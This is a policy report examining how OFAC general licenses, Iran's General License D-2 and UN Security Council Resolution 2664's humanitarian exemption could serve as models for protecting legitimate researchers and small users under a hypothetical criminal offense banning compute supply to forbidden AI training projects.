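# General Licenses and Humanitarian Carve-outs as Models for Protecting Legitimate Access to Compute

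## What would a compute-supply offense forbid, and whom might it hit by mistake?

General licenses and humanitarian carve-outs permit part of what a prohibition would otherwise cover. Governments use them so that a ban aimed at a hostile state, an armed group or a weapons program does not also stop food aid, ordinary trade or scientific work. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, publishes general licenses that anyone who meets their terms may use. The UN Security Council added a humanitarian exemption to its asset freezes with Resolution 2664 in 2022. Export rules, which control the shipment of sensitive goods and technology, make some exceptions for research and small quantities.

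The same legal devices could matter for artificial intelligence. Several proposals would have states agree to forbid certain AI training projects, and such an agreement might rest in part on making it a crime to supply those projects with computing power. Most customers of chip sellers and data centers have nothing to do with any project a treaty would forbid, but a supplier who fears prosecution may still turn some of them away. Sanctions and export law have dealt with that problem for decades.

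### Compute and its suppliers

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that the word covers both the hardware and the amount of work it does. Engineers count that work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic. A large training run might take 10²⁵ of them, a total that Pistillo and colleagues liken to the distance a car has travelled. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

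US export rules use their own measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their TPPs. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips sets its limit at 12 million aggregate TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, converts this to about 750 H100s.

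A government that wants to stop a training run might police the supply of chips because large-scale training needs thousands of them, in buildings with heavy power connections, whereas software and data copy easily and leave little trace. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues that compute is necessary for advanced AI, detectable, countable, and excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold it. Production is also concentrated, since TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The brief compares compute providers with banks, which must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. It describes a system in which a developer would notify a government or an international body before a large run, and the provider would check the notification before granting access. The system would at first apply only to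 large runs, to spare smaller entities.

Supply is an imperfect place to enforce a ban, however. The Board's own brief concedes that smugglers can move chips and that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, which is one reason Pistillo and colleagues would use a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny rather than as the basis for a final judgment.

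In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory asks a cloud firm for 64 H100s. The university exists and the laboratory has a web page, but the firm cannot confirm who funds the work, what the laboratory will train, or whether everyone with a login belongs to the university. In export-control terms, the order comes to about 1 million TPP, roughly a twelfth of the limit in the November 2026 rule.

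### The parts of the offense

A compute-supply offense would make it a crime to knowingly provide chips or computing services to a training project that an agreement or a law forbids. As of late November 2026, no legislature appears to have enacted exactly this offense, but the evidence is mostly American news coverage, which could have missed a provision in another country's criminal code.

The closest proposal to such an offense is probably the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and it would pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful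 AI in the US* (2026) lists the forbidden acts as developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing such systems. These acts all concern the AI system itself, whereas a compute-supply offense would apply one step earlier, to supplying the computing power. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026), but the bill was still in committee after the election and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

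A supply offense that covered only selling or shipping hardware would miss cloud firms, which ship nothing. American export law ran into this problem. Regulators used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the customer received no commodity, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November 2026 rule departs from that advice for certain customers. An offense meant to work today would therefore have to cover renting as well as selling, and perhaps installation and brokering.

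The offense also needs a barred recipient or a barred use. Sanctions often rely on lists of names, which a supplier can search in seconds. A ban on training projects would more likely depend on use, particularly the size of the training run. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the thresholds that treaty advocates have suggested, which differ by a factor of ten thousand: 10²¹ FLOP from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10²³ from Tolga Bilge, 10²⁴ from Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI. Crossing one of these thresholds would often lead to oversight rather than a ban. But some schemes would allow only a single international laboratory to train above a certain size. Bilge's scheme does this above 10²³ FLOP and forbids all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. At least one published draft treaty would combine a cap on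 training with a register of chips.

The university laboratory's position depends heavily on the threshold a treaty adopts. At peak speed, its 64 chips perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Running without a break, they would pass 10²¹ FLOP in a little over four hours, 10²³ in 18 days, 10²⁴ in six months and 10²⁵ in five years. Real training reaches perhaps a third to a half of peak speed, so it would take two to three times as long. Under the US bill, whose pause would apply above 10²⁵ operations according to Landes, the order looks harmless. Under Bilge's threshold, it could be used to complete a barred run within a couple of months. The cloud firm sells hours on chips, so it may be unable to tell one long run from several hundred small experiments that use the same number of hours.

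The danger to innocent customers depends mostly on what state of mind the law requires of the supplier. If the law punishes only a supplier who actually knows that the customer is running a barred project, the cloud firm can accept the laboratory's order with little fear. If recklessness is enough, meaning that a person sees a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, gaps in the firm's information become a legal problem for it. Tom's Guide reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would cover certain people who violate it recklessly. Export regulators take a partly similar approach. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data center that cannot or will not give enough information about its customers presents a "red flag" that the chip exporter must resolve before proceeding. If a criminal court took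 that approach to the laboratory, the firm would have reason to refuse the order simply because it could not complete its checks.

Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill. Both penalties would also apply to attempts to circumvent the prohibitions. They compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A supply offense might well carry a lighter penalty, but even a much shorter sentence would strongly discourage an employee from approving an order, since the employee gains next to nothing from one more customer.

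### Who might be refused

Academic researchers are the clearest example of people the offense might hit by mistake. A university gives accounts to students, visitors and collaborators at other institutions. Its projects also change direction as results come in, so a description of the chips' intended use that is accurate in March may be wrong by June. At a large university, the office that signs the contract may know little about the research. None of this suggests wrongdoing, but a compliance officer would get few clear answers.

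A supply offense could also hit AI safety researchers by mistake, because descriptions of their work can resemble what the ban is meant to stop. Some test models for the ability to deceive people, carry out cyberattacks or copy themselves, and some deliberately train small models to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior. Scholefield and colleagues found that many treaty proposals use the results of such tests to decide whether a developer may continue, and that the science of testing is still immature. Such a treaty would need more of this research, and would need people outside the tested companies to do it. If the offense made providers afraid to serve these researchers, it would weaken the treaty it was meant to enforce.

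An offense could also hit small-scale users by mistake, including start-ups, hospitals that adapt an existing model to their own records, independent programmers and hobbyists. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a training threshold can spare small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers because cutting-edge models cost millions of dollars to train. That is true of duties placed on developers, but a threshold protects small customers less well when the duty falls on the supplier, who must make sure that a customer really is small and is not one of several fronts for the same buyer.

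### Forms of carve-out

Lawmakers have several ways to protect such users, and the differences lie mainly in who makes the decision and when.

| Form | Who decides | Must anyone apply? | When permission can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption: the prohibition itself leaves the conduct out | The authors of the prohibition (a legislature, treaty parties, or an agency writing rules) | No | When they amend the prohibition |
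| General license: a published authorization for a class of transactions | The agency that administers the ban | No | On the license's expiry date, if it has one, or when the agency changes or revokes it |
| License exception: the export rules' counterpart of a general license | The export-control agency | No, though some exceptions require notice or reports | When the agency revises or suspends it |
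| Specific license: an authorization for a named applicant and a described transaction | The agency, after reviewing the application | Yes | At expiry, or earlier if the agency revokes it |

Real rules mix these forms. The November 2026 rule provides for case-by-case review of license applications and excludes commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or posts, if companies report their use. The exclusion does not cover systems that incorporate generative models, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

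Under an exemption, a general license or a license exception, the cloud firm decides for itself whether the laboratory meets the conditions and bears the risk of being wrong. That risk depends partly on who must prove in court that the carve-out applies. Under a specific license, an official decides instead, but the process requires paperwork and a wait that may be too long for a research group with a short grant. If the 64-chip order had to go through that process, many small laboratories would probably not apply. An exemption is the hardest of the four to withdraw, which reassures suppliers but slows a government's response when somebody finds a way to abuse it.

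### Over-compliance and diversion

A carve-out can exist on paper and still fail the people it was written for. Over-compliance is a supplier's refusal of lawful business for fear of breaking a rule; banks call their version de-risking. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A firm that thinks only of money will accept an order when

profit > cost of checking + (probability of trouble × loss if trouble comes).

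Suppose, with invented figures, that the laboratory's order would earn the firm $20,000, that checking it costs $5,000 and that a prosecution would cost $100 million. The firm should then refuse unless it puts the chance of prosecution below about 1 in 6,700. If the order earned ten times as much and the other figures stayed the same, it would be worth accepting at a chance of up to about 1 in 500. The firm therefore has to be surer of small customers than of large ones, even though small orders can contribute least to a barred project. Large orders may carry a higher chance of prosecution, which would narrow the gap. A legal exemption helps by lowering that chance, but only as far as the firm trusts its own reading of the terms, and the firm still has to pay for checking.

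Diversion is the opposite failure, in which permitted goods, money or services pass to someone the prohibition targets. The laboratory might give its logins to an outside company, or it might have been a front from the start. A buyer could also split a large project into many orders that each look like a university's. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over a hundred days would take about 1,160 H100s at peak speed, or about eighteen orders the size of the laboratory's. Splitting the run would be harder than this arithmetic suggests, because chips training one model must exchange data constantly and quickly, which is difficult across data centers.

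The usual defense against splitting is an aggregation rule, which adds together linked purchases, sites or users before testing them against a limit. The November 2026 rule does this for linked data centers. A cloud firm can apply such a rule to its own customers, but it cannot see what those customers rent from its competitors. To catch splitting across providers, somebody would have to collect every provider's orders in one place, and each small customer would have to identify itself well enough for the records to match.

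## How do OFAC general licenses work?

OFAC administers prohibitions far broader than a compute-supply offense would be. Their usual legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a US president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat freeze property and forbid transactions connected with that threat. President George W. Bush used the act against terrorist groups in September 2001, and OFAC carries out his order through the Global Terrorism Sanctions Regulations.

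### From prohibition to permission

These regulations "block" the property of people and organizations that the US government has designated as terrorists or as their supporters. No American may move or pay out blocked property, or provide funds, goods or services to a blocked person. As of June 2026, eCFR's *Global Terrorism Sanctions Regulations* applies the ban to US citizens abroad and the foreign branches of US companies. A company counts as blocked if blocked persons together own half of it or more, even if it isn't on any list. The ban also covers gifts of food, clothing and medicine. Anyone who gives a blocked group technological support, which OFAC defines to include computers, may be blocked as well.

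The core prohibitions begin with a clause such as "Except as otherwise authorized," so OFAC can issue a general or specific license without rewriting the prohibition or going back to Congress.

OFAC drafts a general license, often in consultation with the State Department, and publishes it on its website, in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), or in both. US agencies must normally announce a proposed rule, take comments and delay its effect, but the law exempts rules that involve foreign affairs. In December 2022 OFAC (2022) relied on that exemption to add licenses to 29 sets of sanctions regulations, effective the day they were published. Some licenses never enter the codified regulations, so a user who reads only those regulations can miss a permission. Global Sanctions' *US Legislation*, a list of legal texts, includes a 2026 notice of one such "web" license under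 the terrorism and drug-trade rules.

Nobody has to apply to use a general license, but users must keep records under procedural rules common to OFAC's programs. The terrorism regulations require ten years of recordkeeping for one license, which covers payments to lawyers. A user who misreads the terms and makes a transaction they don't cover has violated the prohibition. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the penalty clause contains no state-of-mind requirement. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation and can bring up to 20 years in prison.

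A license lifts a prohibition "only to the extent specifically stated by its terms", and only under the regulations it refers to. The second limit matters when one group falls under several programs. In 2025, for example, OFAC replaced six licenses concerning the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, with versions that also cover OFAC's separate regulations on foreign terrorist organizations.

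OFAC can amend or revoke a license as quickly as it can issue one. It marks reissues with letters, and *Latest Research System Updates*, the log of a sanctions research service, records a Russia-related license numbered 131J in September 2026, which suggests ten revisions. OFAC sometimes revokes licenses that are no longer needed. In February 2021 it revoked an earlier group of Houthi licenses because the State Department had withdrawn the movement's designation. OFAC's director may also exclude a particular person or transaction from any license, and the exclusion binds everyone who has notice of it. Changes do not alter the legal status of what people did under the old terms.

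### The four licenses of December 2022

Before December 2022, some sanctions programs had humanitarian licenses and others had none. The UN Security Council then adopted Resolution 2664, and OFAC acted eleven days later. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Implements Historic Humanitarian Sanctions Exceptions* (2022) described the result as a standardized baseline across programs. The baseline consists of four licenses with quite different tests.

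- The license for US government business covers the government's employees, contractors and grantees. A charity that spends an American aid grant can therefore use it.
- The license for international organizations works from a list of names. In the terrorism regulations the list includes the UN and its agencies, several development banks, the Red Cross and Red Crescent bodies, the Global Fund and the vaccine alliance Gavi. The list can differ between programs, according to *OFAC Streamlines Humanitarian General Licenses Across Sanctions Programs*, a law firm's summary.
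- The license for nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) depends on what the organization is doing.
- The license for food, medicine and medical devices lets a supplier provide these items to a blocked individual, in quantities that fit personal, noncommercial use. A pharmacy could sell a blocked man his insulin, but not a pallet of it.

The baseline is nearly uniform, but OFAC (2022) did not amend its existing NGO licenses for Iran, Syria and Crimea, so an aid group working in several countries could still face different conditions in each.

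### The NGO license, clause by clause

The NGO license in the terrorism regulations is less than a page long, and its June 2026 text showed no amendment since December 2022. The South Sudan program's version, eCFR's *Certain transactions in support of nongovernmental organizations' activities*, had the same opening wording as of August 2026.

The opening clause authorizes all otherwise prohibited transactions that are "ordinarily incident and necessary" to listed activities by an NGO, as long as the NGO is not blocked. The regulations do not define that phrase or "nongovernmental organization". On an ordinary reading, a transaction must both normally accompany the activity and be needed for it. An organization running clinics could hire trucks, rent a warehouse and pay a local electrician under this clause, but could not buy its director a luxury car. The clause covers transactions connected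 with the NGO's work no matter who carries them out, so the trucking company and the bank can use the license too.

The license also covers some dealings with blocked persons. In guidance on Yemen, OFAC describes its humanitarian licenses as authorizing limited transactions with them. Without that permission, the license would be of little use where a blocked group runs the ports and the power supply.

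The second clause lists the permitted activities, which must be noncommercial and designed to benefit civilians directly. They fall into six groups: basic humanitarian needs, democracy building, education, noncommercial development, environmental protection, and peacebuilding, including the disarmament of fighters. Education covers literacy, access to schooling, international exchanges, and help with education reform. Scientific research is not a separate category, although some research would probably qualify as part of a health or environmental project.

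The main exclusion, in the third clause, is that the license does not cover a transfer of funds if the person who starts or processes it knows, or has reason to know, that the intended beneficiary is blocked. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than recklessness because it can apply to a person who never noticed the warning signs. The clause makes an exception for taxes, fees, import duties, permits, licenses and public utilities, so the clinic operator may pay customs duty to an office that a blocked group controls but may not wire that group a cash grant. The exclusion does not apply to goods and services. If they reach a blocked person, the license covers them only if they meet the general test in the opening clause.

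The fourth clause allows OFAC to issue specific licenses for other work that benefits civilians, such as landmine clearance and economic development. A closing note adds that the license does not excuse anyone from other laws. Those laws include a criminal ban on material support for terrorist organizations, which the regulations describe as distinct from their own prohibition.

An NGO using the license does not have to notify OFAC or file anything beyond what the general record-keeping rules require. By contrast, another license in the same regulations lets lawyers set up defense funds for blocked clients, but the organizer must first send OFAC a copy of the engagement letter, the organizer's name, and the bank and account number.

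### What banks may assume, and when to apply

An aid group can do little with a general license if its bank will not process its payments. Banks see payment instructions and account histories, but rarely the aid work itself. In guidance issued with the 2022 licenses, OFAC therefore told financial institutions that they may "reasonably rely" on information available to them in the ordinary course of business. The protection ends if the bank knows, or has reason to know, that the transaction falls outside the license. A bank that has an NGO's registration papers, a description of its program and a plausible payment to a truck-hire firm need not verify the work on the ground in Yemen, but it cannot ignore a payee whose name matches a blocked person's.

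Under the same guidance, a foreign bank or NGO does not risk US sanctions for handling a transaction that the licenses would permit an American to carry out.

A transaction outside a general license's terms needs a specific license unless another exemption or license covers it. OFAC decides applications case by case and gives priority to humanitarian ones. The NGO would have to apply before paying a blocked official cash for anything other than a tax, fee or similar charge, and probably before starting a commercial project, even one that would help civilians. The license terms alone don't show whether banks found OFAC's assurances sufficient.

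### Iran General License D-2

The closest precedent for computing services comes from the Iran program, which by default bans nearly all exports of goods and services to the country. OFAC began licensing internet tools for Iranians in 2010, starting with free services for personal communication, and added paid services in 2013. *General License D-2*, dated September 23, 2022, dropped the word "personal" and expressly included cloud services for the first time. OFAC presented it as a way to help ordinary Iranians resist censorship and surveillance.

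D-2 permitted services "incident to the exchange of communications over the Internet", such as email, social media, video conferencing, online games, e-learning and automated translation. It also permitted cloud services that supported these or any other transaction the Iran rules already authorized or exempted. For example, hosting for a news site could qualify because the Iran rules exempt news and other information.

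The license also covered software with a low export-control classification, along with a list of consumer hardware such as phones, laptops and routers for up to 50 simultaneous users.

The exclusions were just as specific. D-2 did not authorize:

- services that the provider knew, or had reason to know, were for the Iranian government, apart from free tools open to the public
- supply to most other blocked persons
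- commercial-grade internet connections, such as dedicated lines with guaranteed quality
- web hosting for commercial ventures in Iran.

Its examples do not include model training or scientific computing, and its hardware list does not include data-center AI chips. An Iranian university that wanted to train a model on rented H100s would therefore probably have needed a specific license, and export controls on the chips would have remained a separate obstacle.

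D-2 is no longer in force. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024), a final rule of May 2024, moved most of D-2's terms into section 560.540 of the Iran regulations, and OFAC archived the license. The new section also permits repairs outside Iran and narrows the ban on registering domain names from anyone in Iran to the Iranian government and other blocked persons.

At the same time, OFAC tightened the rule for laptops, tablets and personal computers, which now qualify only if their "adjusted peak performance", a US export-control measure of computing speed, is no more than 1 weighted teraflop, about a trillion operations per second (Federal Register, 2024). A single H100 would exceed that limit many times over. OFAC said it made the change because users could connect many such devices to create high-powered computers. The limit applies to each machine and does not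 cap how many a buyer may acquire, so users may still connect many machines, but the result will be less powerful.

Section 560.540 seems to have changed little since the 2024 rule. *Certain services, software, and hardware incident to communications*, a copy of the section from December 2025, opens with the same wording. The research service's log for September 2026 lists amendments to three other sections of the Iran regulations. One of them, section 560.211, blocks property, and section 560.540 uses it to identify some of the people it excludes. The amendment could therefore have changed who may receive services without altering the license itself.

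A provider has to decide for itself whether a service qualifies. OFAC's FAQs on the section (2024) cover cloud companies whose customers are outside Iran but serve people inside it. OFAC expects such a company to use information available in the ordinary course of business to confirm that the customer is not blocked and that the customer's product falls within a permitted category. It does not generally expect the company to investigate who ultimately uses the product or for what. For example, if the customer runs a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's traffic from censors, the cloud company need not check whether each Iranian is using it to communicate. Payroll software does not normally count as a communication tool, so OFAC expects the company to examine whether supporting it breaks the ban. If a seller bundles several programs, each one must qualify separately.

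### Applying the NGO license to the university laboratory

No government appears to have issued a general license for supplying compute to researchers, so this example is hypothetical. The university laboratory described earlier wants 64 H100s from a cloud firm, which cannot confirm everything about the laboratory's funding, users and plans.

The NGO license lifts a ban that would otherwise cover the aid group's conduct. A compute-supply offense, by contrast, forbids supplying a barred project, so a cloud firm that rents chips to a genuine laboratory commits no offense in the first place. But the firm cannot be sure that the laboratory is genuine. Permission to supply "laboratories that are not barred projects" would not help, because the firm would still have to find out whether the laboratory qualified. A useful license would depend on something the firm can check, such as the size of the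 order or the university's accreditation, and would remain valid if the customer turned out to have lied.

Lawmakers could instead copy the Iran program more closely by forbidding all supply of advanced computing without authorization and then licensing the ordinary uses. General licenses would then have to cover much more activity, and supplying any customer the drafters forgot would be illegal by default. *OFAC a contrario readings* explains that OFAC generally licenses only what it otherwise prohibits, so lawyers can read a license as a sign that the same act would be unlawful without one. Even under a narrow offense, a license for universities might lead a nervous cloud firm to conclude that an identical order from a start-up is illegal.

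With that difference in mind, most of the individual clauses have some equivalent.

| Clause of the NGO license | Equivalent for the laboratory's order | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| The user is an NGO and is not blocked | The customer is a research institution and is not running a barred project | Partly: someone must define the eligible institutions, and "not blocked" assumes a list |
| Listed noncommercial activities | Noncommercial research and teaching | In wording, but the firm cannot easily observe the activity |
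| "Ordinarily incident and necessary" transactions | Storage, networking, technical support and payment | Yes |
| No funds transfers with knowledge or reason to know that a blocked person will benefit | No access for users whom the firm knows, or has reason to know, to be working for a barred project | Yes, with the same uncertainty about "reason to know" |
| Exception for taxes, fees and utilities | None, because the laboratory has no need to deal with a barred project | No |
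| Specific licenses for other activities | Applications for larger or unusual training runs | Yes, if an agency exists to decide them |

Defining the customer should be manageable. OFAC already uses a category that fits universities better than "NGO", since a state university might not count as nongovernmental. Its General License G lets accredited, degree-granting American institutions teach online courses to Iranian students. The license also limits content, covering the humanities and social sciences up to degree level but only introductory courses in science and engineering.

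A cloud firm has more difficulty distinguishing activities by content. Food distribution looks different from arms delivery, and a VPN looks different from payroll software, but the laboratory's experiments and a barred training run may both appear to the firm as H100s working at full load. Checking names, as sanctions do, would also miss a project that nobody had yet identified, although a treaty body could publish a list of known ones. A rule like OFAC's half-ownership rule might extend such a list to a project's subsidiaries.

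The NGO license has no limit on quantity, presumably because more food aid is rarely a danger in itself. A compute license would almost certainly need one. OFAC sets numerical limits in other licenses. The terrorism regulations let Americans exchange personal mail weighing up to 12 ounces with blocked persons, and the Iran list limits the speed of laptops. A speed limit on each device would not work for compute, since a university and a barred project may rent the same chip. The license would have to limit the number of chips in an order, and probably the hours as well.

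The defense-fund license is perhaps the most useful model for what the NGO license lacks. Under a similar rule, the laboratory or the cloud firm would file the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates before the work began, and could then start without waiting for approval. The filings would also give an agency the combined record it would need to catch customers splitting orders across providers. If the agency found that the laboratory was passing its logins to an outside company, a power like that of OFAC's director would let it exclude that customer while keeping the license open to everyone else.

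## What does Resolution 2664 exempt?

The American licenses of December 2022 carried out Resolution 2664, a decision of the UN Security Council. The Council's decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, bind every UN member. The Council maintains sets of sanctions, called regimes, against particular countries and armed groups, and a committee of its members administers each one. In early 2023, fourteen of the fifteen regimes included an asset freeze, which requires states to block the property of people and organizations designated by the Council or a committee, and to stop others from making funds or assets available to them.

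Aid agencies can break the second half of that rule unintentionally. According to *Humanitarian exceptions* (2022), a commentary from the London policy institute Chatham House, both incidental payments during relief work and supplies that end up with a designated group can violate a freeze. Resolution 2664 addresses this with an exemption. No agency issues it or handles applications for it, and only the Council can amend it.

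### Paragraph 1, part by part

Konstandakis reprints the resolution for a Red Cross casebook in *UN Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime*. Paragraph 1 declares that the conduct it describes is permitted and does not violate the Council's asset freezes.

The resolution permits the "provision, processing or payment" of funds and other assets, and the provision of goods and services. Chatham House reads this as covering aid groups that pay money or hand over goods, banks that process the payments, and insurers and freight companies that provide services. The exemption does not restrict which businesses may provide this support, so a company that sells a UN agency computers for its relief office could rely on it, provided the agency needs them for the relief work.

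The conduct must serve the timely delivery of humanitarian assistance or other activities that support basic human needs. The Council did not define either phrase, and noted in the preamble that needs differ with the context. Chatham House argues for a broad reading of "basic human needs", because the same idea in the Afghanistan sanctions has covered health services, education and livelihoods. On that reading, rebuilding a school could qualify even if it is not emergency relief.

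The paragraph is much stricter about whose activities qualify. The eligible providers are:

- the UN, including its programs, funds and specialized agencies
- international organizations
- humanitarian organizations with observer status at the UN General Assembly, and their members
- NGOs that receive government or multilateral funding and take part in a UN response plan, a UN appeal or one of the "clusters" through which the UN coordinates relief
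- the employees, grantees, subsidiaries and implementing partners of any of these
- "appropriate others" whom a sanctions committee adds.

A charity that is funded by private donations and works outside every UN plan is therefore not eligible in its own right. The United Arab Emirates raised this concern after the vote, saying that the text covers most providers but may leave out some genuine ones (United Nations, *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption*, 2022). Such a charity could still qualify by becoming the implementing partner of an eligible organization.

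Partners and employees qualify only "while and to the extent that they are acting in those capacities". If a local charity runs a clinic on a UN grant and also trades in fuel, the exemption covers the clinic but not the fuel business.

A sanctions committee can add providers "within and with respect to" its own mandate. If the Yemen committee added a private charity, for instance, the charity would gain protection only under the Yemen sanctions. The Council set no criteria or deadline for additions and did not require committees to make any. Since these committees normally decide by consensus, one objecting member can probably keep an organization out.

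Paragraph 1 also has no equivalent of the "reason to know" exclusion in the US license for NGOs. If paying a designated official is necessary to get a food convoy through, an eligible agency that knowingly does so does not appear to violate the UN freeze. The exemption does not lift the duty to freeze the official's own bank accounts.

### Asset freezes only

UN sanctions also include arms embargoes, travel bans and bans on trade in particular goods, and Resolution 2664 does not change any of these. According to Chatham House, organizations that send commodities into North Korea must still get the sanctions committee's authorization, a notoriously slow process, and mine-clearance teams still need authorization to import equipment covered by an arms embargo. An aid agency might also need a committee's permission before a designated commander could travel abroad to discuss access for relief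 convoys.

The Council knew about these gaps, and in paragraph 7 it asked the UN Secretary-General to report within nine months on the unintended humanitarian effects of its sanctions, including travel bans and arms embargoes, and to recommend further standing exemptions. Two years later the exemption still covered only asset freezes, as McGowan and Debarre note in *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (Global Observatory, 2024).

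### Safeguards in paragraphs 3 to 6

Paragraph 3, on diversion, "requests" that providers use "reasonable efforts to minimize" any benefit to designated people, including by strengthening their checks and risk management. The Council uses "decides" when it means to bind states, while "requests" is generally not binding. By writing "minimize" instead of "prevent", the Council seems to have accepted that some aid will reach people it has sanctioned. Paragraph 3 does not withdraw the exemption from a provider whose efforts fall short, although a national prosecutor might use weak checks as evidence that a payment was not really for relief.

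Under paragraph 4, the exemption in paragraph 1 prevails over earlier resolutions where they conflict, and it applies to every future asset freeze unless the Council explicitly decides otherwise. Opponents of an exemption now have to win a new negotiation for each regime, as supporters did before 2022.

Under paragraph 5, the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads its humanitarian office (OCHA), briefs each relevant committee eleven months after the resolution's adoption and every twelve months after that. The briefings cover aid delivered under the exemption, any money or resources that reached designated people, providers' precautions, and obstacles to their work. Providers should answer the Coordinator's requests for information within 60 days. When OCHA briefed the Sudan committee in November 2024, it had received no reports of the kind of payments covered by paragraph 5, according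 to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Sanctions Committee Concerning Sudan Receives Briefing* (2024).

This reporting is light. Nobody files anything for an individual transaction, and much of the information comes from organizations that would suffer if they admitted to losing aid. Reporting can also expose them to other risks, which the NGO network ICVA covers in its guidance for members, *UN Security Council Resolution 2664* (2025).

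Paragraph 6 requires the sanctions committees to publish notices that explain to governments how the exemption works under each regime, and to monitor its use, including the risk of diversion, with help from their panels of experts.

### Precedents in Somalia and Afghanistan

The Council had tried narrower exemptions before Resolution 2664. In 2010 it exempted payments for "urgently needed" humanitarian assistance in Somalia, where the armed group Al-Shabaab controlled large areas. The exemption covered the UN, humanitarian organizations with General Assembly observer status, and their implementing partners. It lasted twelve months at a time until the Council made it indefinite in 2020. Chatham House describes it as the only express exemption of its kind for a decade.

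The Afghanistan exemption followed in December 2021, four months after the Taliban took power. It was broader than the Somali exemption because it also covered activities that support basic human needs and did not list eligible providers. Resolution 2664 combined the Afghan exemption's broad purpose with the Somali exemption's closed list of providers, which had by then grown to include NGOs in the UN's response plan. The Council had already used much the same combination for Haiti in October 2022.

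Negotiating one country at a time was slow. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reports that more than 22 million Afghans faced crisis or emergency levels of hunger by October 2021, two months before the exemption. It argues that in both countries the negotiations wasted time while sanctions worsened the crisis.

### The votes, and the two-year trial

Ireland and the United States circulated the first draft of Resolution 2664 on 2 November 2022, according to *Sanctions* (2022), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council. The Council adopted it on 9 December by 14 votes to none, with India abstaining.

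The main dispute was over whether the exemption should cover the sanctions on ISIL (the Islamic State group) and Al-Qaida. Unlike most sanctions regimes, this one applies to groups across many countries, so the International Peace Institute (2024) considers its inclusion particularly important. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution Extending the Application of Resolution 2664* (2024), China, France, Russia, India and Kenya had doubts about including it, while the United Kingdom, Brazil, Mexico and Norway were in favor. As a compromise, paragraph 2 applied the exemption to this regime for two years, with the Council to decide before the end of that period whether to extend it.

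India did not think the compromise went far enough. Its representative told the Council that terrorist groups in her region, some of them already on UN lists, had reinvented themselves as humanitarian and civil society organizations to raise funds and recruit fighters. India had asked for stronger reporting and a more active role for the experts who monitor the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions. The closed provider list partly addresses this objection, since a front organization cannot qualify merely by calling itself a charity. It could still try to become the local partner of an eligible organization, and the resolution relies on that organization to detect it.

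The trial gave the doubters some leverage, because the exemption would lapse for the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions unless the Council extended it. Any of the five permanent members could veto an extension. In the 2024 negotiations, however, nearly everyone wanted to continue the exemption. The first draft, from Switzerland and the United States, extended it indefinitely. Russia wanted another two-year limit, closer monitoring, stronger language on diversion, and text addressing sanctions that states impose without the Council. Russia objected to the second draft under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a member objects by a deadline.

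Russia did not get its time limit, but it won some changes of wording. Resolution 2761 refers to reported cases in which ISIL and Al-Qaida used nonprofit organizations as fronts. The Coordinator's briefings must now cover the effect on the people who receive aid. Providers should use reasonable efforts to "eliminate or in any event minimize" benefits to designated people. The practical effect of adding "eliminate" is probably small, because "in any event minimize" keeps the old standard as a fallback. McGowan and Debarre expect the new wording to lead to more spending on risk management and data collection.

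All fifteen members voted for the resolution on 6 December 2024. According to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *General issues relating to sanctions* (2024), the Swiss representative credited the exemption with getting more aid to people in need, and the American representative reported seeing no concrete evidence of significant diversion. Their governments had written the resolution. Russia and China also voted in favor but criticized sanctions imposed outside the Council. Russia called them a serious obstacle to humanitarian exemptions, and China argued that they harm relief work more than the Council's own sanctions do.

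### Why states still need their own rules

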